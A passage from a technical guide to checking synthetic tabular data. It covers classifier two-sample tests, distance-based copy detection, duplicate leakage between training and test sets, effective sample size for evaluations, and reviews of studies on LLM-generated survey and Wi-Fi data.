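If $\sigma$ is too large, the test compares little more than the column averages. At $\sigma = 10$, the squared discrepancy in the example falls from 0.033 to 0.000005. A common remedy is to set $\sigma$ to the median distance between records. The columns also need a common scale. In a wide table, one broken relation may change the distances too little to be detected, so a low discrepancy can't replace the list of worst pairs.

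### Distances that are too large or too small

The distance to the closest real record, introduced above as a test for copying, can also help find implausible records. A synthetic patient is worth checking if it is further from the closest real patient than 99% of real patients are from their nearest neighbours. The record may describe an impossible patient or just a rare one.

Gupta and colleagues also look for copies using the ratio of a synthetic record's distances to the nearest and second-nearest real records, $d_1/d_2$. If a synthetic patient is 0.02 from one real patient and 0.40 from the next nearest, the ratio is 0.05, and the record is probably a near-copy of the first patient. Where many patients resemble each other, the two distances are similar and the ratio is close to 1.

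Measuring distance in the other direction, from each real record to the nearest synthetic one, finds kinds of patient that the generator never produces. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) points out that a generator that returned the real data unchanged would look perfect on both resemblance and coverage, so the search for copies is still necessary.

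Measuring distances between synthetic and real records would not detect the blood pressure fault. All four combinations exist in the real data, so every synthetic record has an exact real match, but the synthetic data has the combinations in the wrong proportions.

### Training a classifier to spot the synthetic records

The most general check is to train a classifier to distinguish real records from synthetic ones, often called a classifier two-sample test:

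1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic records and label them accordingly.
2. Remove identifiers and put both datasets in the same format.
3. Train a classifier on 70% of the records.
4. Score it on the other 30%.

The score is usually the AUC, which *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines for this purpose as

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(h(x^{+}) > h(x^{-})\big)$$

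where $h$ is the classifier's estimate that a record is real, $x^+$ is a random real record and $x^-$ a random synthetic one. Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it always ranks the real record higher.

In the blood pressure example, the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.73. It rates a record as more likely to be real if the columns agree. A logistic regression on the same two columns would have an AUC of 0.5, because it adds up a separate contribution from each column and neither column on its own differs between the datasets. The logistic regression that Slokom and colleagues used has the same weakness.

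Kapar and colleagues recommend well-tuned *gradient-boosted trees*, which combine many small decision trees and can learn that two values rarely occur together. A poorly tuned classifier makes the synthetic data look better than they are. *XGenBoost* (2026) tries 32 combinations of settings on separate validation data before it calculates the final score on a test set.

Small test sets give noisy scores. With 90 real and 90 synthetic records, a classifier that has learned nothing will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. A score well below 0.5 is no better than 0.5 and can be a sign of copying. If a real record is in the training set and its synthetic copy is in the test set, the classifier will tend to classify the copy as real.

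Kapar and colleagues' main contribution is to use the classifier to find out *what* is wrong. One method, permutation importance, shuffles a column in the test data and measures how much the classifier's error $L$ rises:

$$\text{PFI}_j = L(\text{column } j \text{ shuffled}) - L(\text{original data})$$

Shuffling either blood pressure column would lower the AUC from 0.73 to 0.5, so both would be at the top of the list. This identifies the columns involved but not the fault. To find the fault, the reviewer can change one value in a record and see how the classifier's estimate of the probability that the record is real changes. For a patient who takes tablets, changing "high blood pressure" from no to yes raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.66. For a patient who takes none, the same change lowers it from 0.66 to 0.07. Curves that go in opposite directions suggest a broken relation between columns.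 Here their average is flat, so a plot of only the average effect would not show the problem.

### Harmless differences that give the data away

A classifier uses any difference it finds, including irrelevant ones. If the real table has "F" and "M" and the synthetic one has "female" and "male", the AUC will be 1 even if everything else is perfect. A trailing space, a different code for missing values, or dates with and without a time can have the same effect. Differences in rounding are nearly as bad. If real weights have one decimal place and synthetic weights are whole numbers, the classifier can recognise about 90% of the real records from that column alone.

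If the AUC is close to 1, the reviewer should therefore look at the columns the classifier relied on most before rejecting the batch. If they differ in format, the reviewer should convert both datasets to the same format, train a new classifier, and repeat this until the remaining differences are real. Some format differences matter, for example to a program that has to read decimals, but a script can fix them without generating new data.

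Coding mismatches can affect other comparisons too. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares language models' answers to a 68-item work survey with those of Lithuanian employees. Thirteen items are worded in reverse, so that agreement means a low score. The human answers to these items had been flipped, but the original scoring had not flipped the models' answers. This gave the wrong sign to the models' correlation between any reversed item and any normal one, affecting 715 of the 2,278 item pairs. Correcting the error changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

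A high AUC can also come from faults in single columns, which the KS test would already have found. To isolate the relations between columns, a script can replace each continuous value with its rank within its column, divided by the number of rows in that dataset. Every column then has the same even distribution in both datasets, so a classifier can tell them apart only by using those relations.

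### GPT-2 and CTGAN

In *Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data*, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested increasingly complex relations between columns. They used three public datasets: Adult (45,222 census records), Breast Cancer (569 tumour samples with 30 measurements) and Credit (284,807 card transactions). They generated data with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by putting real rows in the prompt and by fine-tuning it with the GReaT method, and compared the results with those from CTGAN, a neural network designed for tables. They ran each method 15 times on each dataset, each time using 70% of the real data and holding back the rest.

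Prompting often produced invalid rows, which made up 63% of the output for Credit, 34.8% for Adult and 1.3% for Breast Cancer. The researchers removed these rows before the comparisons.

The table gives the KS gap for the worst continuous column in the best of the 15 runs, so every method looks better than it would in a typical run. Adult has no continuous columns.

| Source of rows | Breast Cancer | Credit |
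|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Prompted GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Held-out real data | 0.11 | 0.01 |

On the Breast Cancer dataset, the rows from prompted GPT-2 were closer to the training data than real held-out samples were. The researchers suspect that the model copied the rows in its prompts with a few values changed. Some of the difference may be due to sample size, since the held-out set had only about 171 records and small samples vary more by chance. Still, when synthetic data is closer to the training data than real held-out data is, it should be checked for copies.

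The researchers measured the association between pairs of columns as $\sqrt{\chi^2/(n \cdot df)}$, where $df$ is the degrees of freedom. The data from prompted GPT-2 had little of the original structure, even though its results on single columns were excellent. If the model did change a few values in each copied row, it may have broken the relations between columns while hardly affecting the individual columns. The associations in data from fine-tuned GPT-2 resembled the real ones in all three datasets.

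Whether it also beat CTGAN is unclear. The researchers first write that CTGAN was better on Breast Cancer and Credit, but their table shows the opposite, and they later try to explain why CTGAN was worse. Their measure, the determinant of the difference between the two association matrices, is unsuitable anyway because it can be zero when the matrices are very different. With three columns, if a generator loses one correlation of 0.92 and keeps the other two, the determinant is exactly 0, the same score as a perfect match.

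They also grouped related columns into clusters. In Adult, the synthetic data from both trained methods had the right number of clusters, but occupation was grouped with income and capital gains instead of with sex and family relationship. In Credit, the real data had two clusters, CTGAN's had three and GPT-2's had four.

For sets of three and four columns, the researchers identified the cumulants that stood out in the training data and checked whether they also stood out in the synthetic data. They left out prompted GPT-2 because it had done badly on pairs. The table gives the median share of these cumulants that the other two methods reproduced.

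| Dataset | Order | CTGAN | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Third | 78% | 56% |
| | Fourth | 89% | 75% |
| Breast Cancer | Third | 0% | 11% |
| | Fourth | 0% | 33% |
| Credit | Third | 33% | 22% |
| | Fourth | 33% | 11% |

Both methods were better at leaving out relations that were absent from the training data, with medians from 67% to 100%.

These figures suggest that complex relations were mostly lost in two of the three datasets, but there are several reasons for caution. In Breast Cancer and Credit, the largest cumulants of the held-out real data also differed from those of the training data, so even a perfect generator might have scored badly. The paper does not report a score for the held-out data. Its totals are exact powers (for Adult, 1,728 sets of three, or 12³), so it apparently counts every ordering separately and includes sets that repeat a column. A set that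 only repeats one column measures that column's shape rather than a relation between columns. Nearly all the printed rates are multiples of one ninth, even where the table lists thousands of cumulants, so the rates may be based on far fewer comparisons than the table suggests.

The paper advises researchers not to train models on synthetic data at all. That advice goes well beyond the paper's evidence, which comes from CTGAN and a model that was already six years old.

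### Current models can make relations too strong

Recent language models have a different problem. In August 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (*Plausible but Not Valid*) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real employees, including age, education and position, and had each model answer the survey as each employee would. The October study extended this to 47 models. It scores the columns by how closely the distribution of answers to each item matches that of all 263 surveyed employees, and the relations by how closely the pattern of the 2,278 correlations matches. A perfect score is 1 for both.

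| Source of answers | Single items | Pattern of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Each item drawn independently | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Median of 47 language models | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The second row is the blood pressure example on a larger scale, with nearly perfect columns but no relations between them. Most language models showed the reverse, with a fairly good pattern of correlations but poor individual columns. Newer models were no better as a group. In 5 of 10 product lines, the latest release scored clearly lower overall than an earlier one.

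The pattern score ignores the size of the correlations, so it would still be 1 if every correlation were 50% larger than in the real data. This matters because the median model's answers had an average correlation of 0.36 between items, compared with 0.22 among the employees. When a model simulates an enthusiastic employee, it seems to make almost all the answers enthusiastic, while real people are less consistent. A researcher who used such data could find effects that don't exist. The August study tested seven indirect effects, such as one attitude influencing performance through another, that were negligible in the real data, and two of them appeared in the median model's answers.

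*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar findings from work in which neither personal descriptions nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, and from other work in which models answered too consistently. More information about each person helps. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models that saw 50% to 80% of a person's real answers filled in the rest in a way that reproduced the underlying groups of related items in the human data. Only one model did so when given 20%. However, filling gaps in real records is easier than generating whole ones.

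The August study also trained classifiers to distinguish the models' answers from the employees'. Every model was easy to detect, with a median AUC of 0.992 and a minimum of 0.966. The independently drawn answers, which had no relations between columns, had an AUC of only 0.68. That figure is the average for a logistic regression and a random forest. The logistic regression should have scored about 0.5, since each column's distribution matched the employees', which would put the random forest at about 0.86. Even so, faults in single columns, such as too few extreme answers, probably did more than faulty correlations to make the language models' answers detectable.

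A small real sample limits conclusions about correlations. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everything against only the 100 employees, a second group of 100 real employees reached 0.73 for the pattern of correlations, and the best language models reached 0.78. Those models were therefore as good as real people by this measure at this sample size. On single items, however, the second group scored 0.99 and no model exceeded 0.90.

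Correcting individual columns can damage the relations between them. The October study included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of text. One of these models, Decider v1.1, scored 0.63 for single items and 0.34 for correlations when the researchers rounded each item's average to the nearest answer. It scored 0.95 and 0.07 when they drew each answer at random from the probabilities. The earlier advice to have a model state probabilities and a script draw the values will lead to the same result, unless the probabilities for each field depend on the values already drawn.

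### Synthetic Wi-Fi traffic

Rules about which values belong together can preserve at least some relations between columns. Kampourakis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Max the Wi-Fi standard, descriptions of the attacks, and rules about the range and dependencies of 16 features. Each model produced a million rows, of which 97% were normal traffic, 2% flooding attacks and 1% impersonation attacks. The published outline of the procedure is a program that draws values and redraws any row that breaks a rule, so the models probably ran code instead of writing the rows themselves.

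Some columns still differed clearly. The largest KS gaps for ChatGPT-5 (0.29) and Gemini (0.31) were in the duration field. The largest for Claude and Qwen, about 0.15 each, were in the length of the transmission.

The study reports average cosine similarities of about 0.98 between real and synthetic data as evidence of overall similarity. Cosine similarity measures whether two records, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. It is almost always high when all values are positive and some columns have much larger numbers than others. For example, a 61-year-old who is 160 cm tall and weighs 64 kg has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with a 25-year-old who is 190 cm tall and weighs 90 kg. The features seem not to have been rescaled, since the average distance between records was about 1,000. ChatGPT-5 also had the highest average cosine similarity even though its duration column was poor.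 The study's other evidence about structure is overlap in two-dimensional PCA plots, which can hide a broken relation between columns. The study doesn't compare correlation matrices or train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones.

The best evidence that useful relations survived comes from classifiers trained on the synthetic traffic and tested on real traffic:

| Classifier | Lowest F1 score | Highest F1 score |
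|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| Random forest | 0.909 | 0.930 |
| Neural network | 0.673 | 0.802 |

The researchers suggest that the synthetic data preserved the sharp thresholds that tree-based methods use, but not the finer variation that a neural network needs. This is plausible, but they give no scores for the same classifiers trained on real traffic, so the neural network may simply have been worse at this task. In a preliminary test, they had a model generate examples of recently discovered attacks from a description. LightGBM then reached an F1 score of 0.72 on real examples. That score may be closer to what to expect when no statistics from real attacks are available.

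### Data in several linked tables

Many databases keep patients in one table and their visits in another. Each visit has a *foreign key*, a field with the identifier of the patient it belongs to. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues listed nine ways in which synthetic versions of such databases can fail:

| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted column | Salaries are 20% too high | KS test |
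| Lost correlation | Hours worked no longer relate to the hourly rate | Difference between correlation matrices |
| Lost differences between groups | Engineers' salaries have the wrong distribution | KS test within each department |
| Orphaned records | A visit belongs to a patient who doesn't exist | Look up every foreign key |
| Wrong number of linked records | Every account has 25 transactions instead of 5 to 50 | KS test on the counts |
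| Poor training data | A model reaches 60% of the AUC it would have with real data | Train on synthetic, test on real |
| Leaked records | Rows are near-copies of real ones | Distance to closest record |
| Detectable membership | An attacker can tell whose data the generator used | Membership inference attack |
| Lost edge cases | Missing values and rare categories disappear | Compare their rates |

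Only the orphaned records and the wrong number of linked records are specific to linked tables. Comparing averages can easily miss the second problem, because 25 transactions per account may be close to the real average.

Relations can also cross tables, for example if patients with diabetes have more visits. A script can check these relations by adding summaries to each patient's row, such as the number of visits and their average length. All the earlier methods work on the resulting single table. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which a classifier given such summaries detected synthetic databases better than simpler tests did.

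A database can pass on the combined score for links between tables even when many of those links are broken. Foreign keys count for 35% of the score, and the pass mark is 70%. If half of all visits belonged to nonexistent patients and everything else were perfect, the database would score 82.5% and pass. A program that looks up the patient for each visit could crash on the first missing patient, so even one visit without a patient should count as a failure.

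Their tests of three generators, none of them language models, also show that high scores for column relations don't guarantee useful training data. On a database of Formula 1 races, ClavaDDPM scored best for relations within tables (83.5%) and between them (93.8%), but worst for training prediction models (26.5%, against 56.4% and 58.0% for the others). The way the tests chose which column to predict may partly explain this.

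The framework doesn't check patterns over time. A patient could have the right number of visits, with realistic values in each, but recover before falling ill. Date-order rules catch some of these errors. To catch others, the reviewer can compare how values change from one visit to the next, for example by adding each patient's change in weight between visits as a new column in both datasets.

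## Deciding whether to use, repair or regenerate the data

The checks will find faults in almost every batch. How much a fault matters depends on what the records are for. If height and weight are unrelated in a batch of patient records, the batch is useless for studying obesity, but it may still be good enough to test whether a hospital's booking system can load 6,000 patients.

### Which faults matter for which use

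| Use | Faults that do the most harm | Faults that often do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Wrong labels, lost relations between the label and other fields, missing kinds of case | Repeated identifiers, if the model never uses them |
| Building a test set | Wrong answers, duplicates, overlap with the training data | Wrong class proportions, if each class gets its own score |
| Trying out software | Broken links between tables, data with no gaps or odd values | Wrong averages, weak correlations |
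| Estimating facts about a population | Shifted distributions, too little variation, relations that are too strong | Clumsy wording in free text |

When synthetic data is used to test software, records that fail the schema check are worth keeping, because a batch of only valid records may not test the program's error handling.

Estimating facts about a population is the most demanding use of synthetic data, because generating more records adds no information about real people. Suppose a prompt states that 10% of 500 real patients have diabetes, an estimate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A table of 100,000 synthetic patients generated from that prompt would appear to reduce the error to 0.1 points, but the rate still comes from only 500 people.

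Sometimes it is better to collect real data. AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) lists specialised documents such as legal filings, languages with little training text, high-stakes fields such as medicine, and groups of users that models tend to misrepresent. It also lists any case where nobody can verify that the records are realistic. This advice comes from practitioners and includes no measurements, but the last point applies to every check that needs reference data.

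### When 1,000 test items count as 50

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 exam questions for testing another model, and the set turns out to be 50 distinct questions with 20 copies of each. The tested model gets 80% right. The usual standard error for a share $p$ of $n$ independent items is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} = 1.3 \text{ points}$$

If the model answers every copy of a question in the same way, there are only 50 independent results, and the standard error is 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval widens from 77.5%–82.5% to about 67%–89%. The wider range is a Wilson interval, which suits small samples better than adding and subtracting two standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals fail for small tests and for tests with groups of related questions.

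Questions are more often similar than identical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this case:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The sum is large when answers to questions in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. The formula gives 5.7 points for exact copies and about 1.3 for unrelated questions.

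With equal groups of $m$ questions whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$, a simpler formula gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 rephrasings of each question and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.1 points. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages.

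For *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people who disclose mental health problems, the researchers wrote five versions of each questionnaire item. To be cautious, they averaged the results within each of 42 symptoms and used 42 as the sample size.

If some questions have more copies than others, the score itself is also wrong. A question with 200 copies counts 200 times, so one wrong answer can lower the score by 20 points.

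### How duplicates leak into the test set

Duplicates cause a different problem when someone splits a batch at random into training and test sets. A model can memorise a record in training and then meet its copy in the test. If a share $q$ of the records goes into the training set, the probability that a test record with $k$ copies in total has at least one of them in training is about

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{k-1}$$

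With an 80/20 split, that is 80% for a pair and 96% for a record that occurs three times.

Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, measured the effect of duplicate records in real data on experimental solar cells. The 23,620 records had only 12,933 distinct descriptions, mostly because laboratories report several cells made to the same recipe. After a random split, 56.9% of the test records had a duplicate in the training set. The researchers then built a lookup table that predicted each cell's efficiency only from its duplicates. Under the conditions of an earlier study, its average error was 2.934 percentage points, compared with 2.936 for the best published model.

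When Han and Zhou kept all duplicates on the same side of the split, the lookup table did no better than predicting the same value for every cell. Prediction was harder still on splits by publication and by institution, because cells from one laboratory share its practices even when their recipes differ. These splits also changed which model looked best. Among seven models, the ranking on a random split had a median correlation of -0.25 with the ranking on a split by institution.

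Leakage is also common in image collections. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product photographs, a random split by filename left 60.5% of the test images with an identical copy in the training set. The model was right on 43.8% of the images with a copy and 28.7% of the rest. Products with many copies may also be easier to recognise, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

A new random split does not fix duplication between training and evaluation data. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test documents and 35.4% of the validation documents in their collection had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

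A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Remove exact duplicates from the whole batch.
2. Put near-duplicates in one group. Records from the same response, or from prompts with the same example row, belong together too.
3. Assign whole groups to training or testing by hashing the name of the group. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends this over a random shuffle, which can move old records to the other side when the dataset grows.
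4. Fit any scaling or feature selection on the training records only, as *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) advises.
5. Search for near-duplicates across the finished split.

Duplicates with different labels need attention before the data is split. No model can be right on both copies, so they limit the score a model can reach. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) looks for such duplicates in a well-known archive of time series.

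### Designing a test on real data

Splitting synthetic records into training and test sets measures only how well a model predicts other synthetic records. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) labels each setup with the training data before an arrow and the test data after it, using S for synthetic and R for real. S → S is the split just described, S → R trains on synthetic records and tests on real ones, R+S → R adds synthetic records to the real training data, and R → R is the baseline. If a report gives only "accuracy", readers can't tell which setup it refers to.

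A fair S → R test follows a few rules:

- *Set the real test records aside first.* *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* requires test data that played no part in training or tuning the generator. For a prompted model, this rules out test rows as examples and also averages calculated from them.
- *Train on equal numbers.* *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) compares only models trained on the same number of synthetic samples. The real baseline should have that number too.
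- *Use several kinds of model.* *TabFORGE* (2026) combines nine tuned predictors. Fewer may be enough, since *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the scores of four kinds of model were strongly correlated.
- *Generate more than one batch.* One good result may be luck, and the spread between batches shows how much.
- *Score every class.* The macro-averaged F1 score gives a rare class the same weight as a common one.

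The last rule matters most when positive cases are rare. In *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026), one synthetic table had columns drawn independently of one another, so it contained no relation for a model to learn. A model trained on it still classified 88.3% of real records correctly, compared with 93.1% after training on real data. The ratio of 0.95 would pass the 0.90 threshold that Gupta and colleagues set. But the model trained on the synthetic table never correctly identified a positive case, so its F1 score was 0, and its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

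Even a well-designed test covers only one prediction task. It also cannot detect copying, since a generator that returned its training rows unchanged would match the real baseline exactly. A low score is ambiguous, because it can come from a badly chosen cut-off or from a shortcut, as in the malware study. The test therefore cannot replace the comparisons of columns and relations. Those comparisons are not sufficient either, because *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff* found that measures of resemblance were a poor guide to how useful a table was for training.

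### Survey samples with the right shape and the wrong people

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) shows how one batch of synthetic data can suit one use and fail another. The researchers gave four language models profiles of real people from a 2024 survey across the European Union, including their age, job, country and trust in institutions. The models answered questions about artificial intelligence as if they were each person, and the researchers combined the answers into three scores from 1 to 4. They also trained ordinary prediction models on the real answers and tested them on people left out of training.

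The table covers the general attitude score, for 10,935 people. The spread is the standard deviation divided by the real one.

| Source | Spread | Wasserstein distance | Correlation with the person's own score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
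| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

GPT came closest to the real distribution but predicted individuals poorly. The published figures imply that the real scores had a standard deviation of about 0.58, so predicting the average score for everyone would have given a typical error of that size, slightly smaller than GPT's.

The random forest had the opposite problem. It predicted individuals best, but its scores had less than half the real spread. This is a consequence of good prediction. If $X$ is what the profile says and $Y$ is the person's score, then

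$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The best prediction for a person is the average for people with the same profile, so the predictions vary only as much as those averages do. They leave out the variation among people who share a profile. Adding random variation would restore the spread but make the individual predictions worse.

GPT's distribution was closer to the real one than the others were, but it was still not close. The largest gap between its cumulative distribution and the real one was 0.23, far above the 0.05 margin used as an example for single columns.

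The models did better at ordering group averages, mostly ranking age and education groups correctly on two of the three scores. The correlations were above 0.98, though each rests on only a few groups. But the models often exaggerated the differences between groups. In the general score, the gaps between education groups were 1.8 times too large for GPT and 3.4 times too large for Grok. All four models did badly on the third score, which covered specific uses of AI at work such as monitoring staff. Their averages were 0.26 to 0.69 points too low, and each model's typical error was larger than if it had predicted the average for everyone.

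D'Ecclesiis and colleagues conclude that a synthetic sample must be tested for the property its users need, and decline to combine the results into one score. By that standard, GPT's answers might be good enough for trying out a questionnaire, but not for filling in answers for someone who did not respond or estimating how much education matters. The study also used real profiles, so it does not show whether a model could invent a representative set of Europeans.

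### Choosing between batches without labelled data

Often someone has several synthetic batches, from different prompts or models, but the only real records they have are unlabelled, so they can't run an S → R test. *SYNQUE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) compared measures that might predict which batch would train the best model on four tasks: judging the sentiment of financial tweets, turning questions into database queries, recognising images, and navigating websites.

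Maximum mean discrepancy compares the real and synthetic inputs directly. Proxy-A-distance trains a classifier to tell them apart and converts its error rate $\varepsilon$ into a distance, $1 - 2\varepsilon$. MAUVE compares two collections of text and penalises both unrealistic texts and missing kinds of text. LENS, the researchers' own method, uses one language model to describe how the real and synthetic data differ, and another to rate each synthetic example using that description.

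The table gives the average result on real data for the three batches that each measure ranked highest. Each task has its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | All batches | Maximum mean discrepancy | MAUVE | Proxy-A-distance | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 49.6 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 52.0 |
| Database queries | 37.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Images | 56.9 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
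| Web navigation | 25.8 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 26.3 |

Choosing batches by almost any measure was better than choosing at random for the two text tasks, but it hardly helped with images and web navigation. The eight-point gain that Chen and Zhong highlight comes from one of three databases. They recommend LENS for complex tasks and say that only its larger version had consistently positive correlations with real performance, but their results include a correlation of -0.28 for that version on one set of images. Choosing by maximum mean discrepancy, a much simpler measure, also gave better batches on average than LENS in all four tasks.

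For database queries, a measure of variety within each batch has an average rank correlation with performance of 0.48 in one table and about -0.5 in another. The real data changed between the tables, but the measure doesn't use it, so the sign may be reversed in one of them.

More real inputs made the rankings more reliable. MAUVE's average rank correlation with performance on database queries was 0.23 with 25 real inputs and 0.67 with 50. None of these measures uses the labels, so a batch with every label reversed would keep its rank, and someone still has to check a sample of labels by hand.

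### What to repair, discard or generate again

| Fault | Action | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or repeated identifier | Create a new one in code | Links from other tables need the same change |
| Missing label | Fill it in | Only if the request fixed the class |
| Several spellings of one category | Convert them to one | The meaning must be clear |
| Wrong total or body mass index | Recalculate it | Only if the values behind it are plausible |
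| Missing measurement | Leave it missing | The true value does not exist |
| Truncated or unreadable record | Discard it | Count the losses in each class |
| Contradiction between fields | Discard the record | Unless something shows which field is wrong |
| Copy of a real record | Discard it and find the cause | Other copies may be harder to spot |
| Favourite values, missing classes, lost relations | Change the prompt or use code | Editing single records cannot restore a distribution |

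A missing value can be filled in safely if other information determines it. For example, the class in the request determines the label, and height and weight determine the body mass index. But nothing determines a synthetic patient's missing weight, and filling such gaps with the average weight creates a spike at the average and reduces the variation. If 20% of weights are missing and the rest have a standard deviation of 12 kg, filling the gaps this way lowers the standard deviation to 10.7 kg and reduces the correlation with height by about a tenth.

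Wrong class proportions can sometimes be repaired by discarding records. Suppose half of 1,000 synthetic patients have diabetes, but the real share is 10%. Keeping all 500 patients without diabetes and a random 56 of the others brings the share to about 10% and discards 444 records. This works only if the patients within each class are realistic. If the model assigned diabetes regardless of age and weight, the smaller table will have the same fault.

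Repair is suitable for a single faulty record, but the same fault in hundreds of records usually comes from the prompt, the settings or the code. Whoever repairs the data should keep the raw output and rerun the checks afterwards, since a repair can break a rule that the record had satisfied.

### From 1,000 requests to 690 records

An invented example shows how filtering can change a batch. A researcher sends 1,000 requests, each for the record of one surgical patient. In 100 of them, the prompt says the patient had a transfusion, so the record needs two extra fields, for the date and the number of units.

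| Filter | Removed | Left | Transfusion patients left | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Does not parse | 40 | 960 | 88 | 9.2% |
| Breaks the schema | 60 | 900 | 70 | 7.8% |
| Exact duplicate | 110 | 790 | 62 | 7.8% |
| Near-duplicate | 50 | 740 | 58 | 7.8% |
| Implausible values | 50 | 690 | 46 | 6.7% |

Another 25 records had no label, but the researcher filled it in from the request, so they stayed in the batch.

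Every filter removed only faulty or redundant records, yet the share of transfusion patients fell by a third. Only 46% of their longer records survived, compared with 72% of the others. In general, if a class makes up a share $p$ of the requests and a share $a$ of its records survives, while a share $b$ of the others does, its final share is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.46}{0.10 \times 0.46 + 0.90 \times 0.716} = 6.7\%$$

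About 56 more requests for transfusion patients would bring their share back to 10%, though it would take somewhat more if the new records repeat old ones. The group might still include too few patients with many complications. If long records were cut off at the length limit, those patients' records were the most likely to be lost, and further requests under the same limit would lose them again. The researcher should raise the limit before requesting more records.

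Removing duplicates can also shift the distribution. A model tends to repeat its most typical patient, so deleting the copies may leave too few typical patients. Here duplicates and near-duplicates account for 160 of the 310 lost records, which suggests making the records more varied before requesting more. The comparison of columns and their relations with real data should also come after the last filter, because the raw batch includes records that the filters remove.

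### Preventing faults with code

Many of these losses are avoidable if code does the parts that language models do badly, above all drawing random values:

1. A script creates the identifier, such as a random UUID.
2. It takes the class from a quota, for example 100 patients with a transfusion and 900 without, in shuffled order.
3. It draws the main values together, so that weight depends on height and diabetes depends on age.
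4. The model receives these values and writes only what is left, such as a clinical note.
5. The script puts its own values back into the finished record, in case the model changed any.

If each class has its own prompt, the wording may reveal the label. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes this problem in datasets whose two classes came from different sources. In one set of captions, a classifier's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 after the researchers gave both classes the same presentation. Using one prompt for all classes and changing only the values is therefore better.

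The model can also write the whole generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested FASTGEN, which writes a sampling script for each field, on nine datasets with 222 fields. For each dataset, they compared 100 records from the scripts with 100 that the same Llama model had written directly. The scripts' numerical columns were closer to the real ones in seven of eight datasets, and their categorical columns in eight of nine. The numerical exception was a table of disaster-prevention projects whose columns did not follow any simple formula.

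FASTGEN's columns also contained more distinct words in every dataset, which Nguyen and colleagues count as an advantage. But real columns contain repeated values, and in five of the nine datasets the scripts produced too much variety. In those five, the records that the model wrote directly were closer to the real data in how much the values in a column overlapped.

The scripts can also omit rare values in categorical fields, because the model lists only the most frequent ones. If a script still fails after three attempts at correction, FASTGEN fills the field with blanks or a placeholder, which a count of missing values should catch. According to the FASTGEN paper's cost estimates, scripts become cheaper than direct generation at about 175 records, so saving money is not a reason to use them for smaller batches.

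### When the model writes a faulty generator

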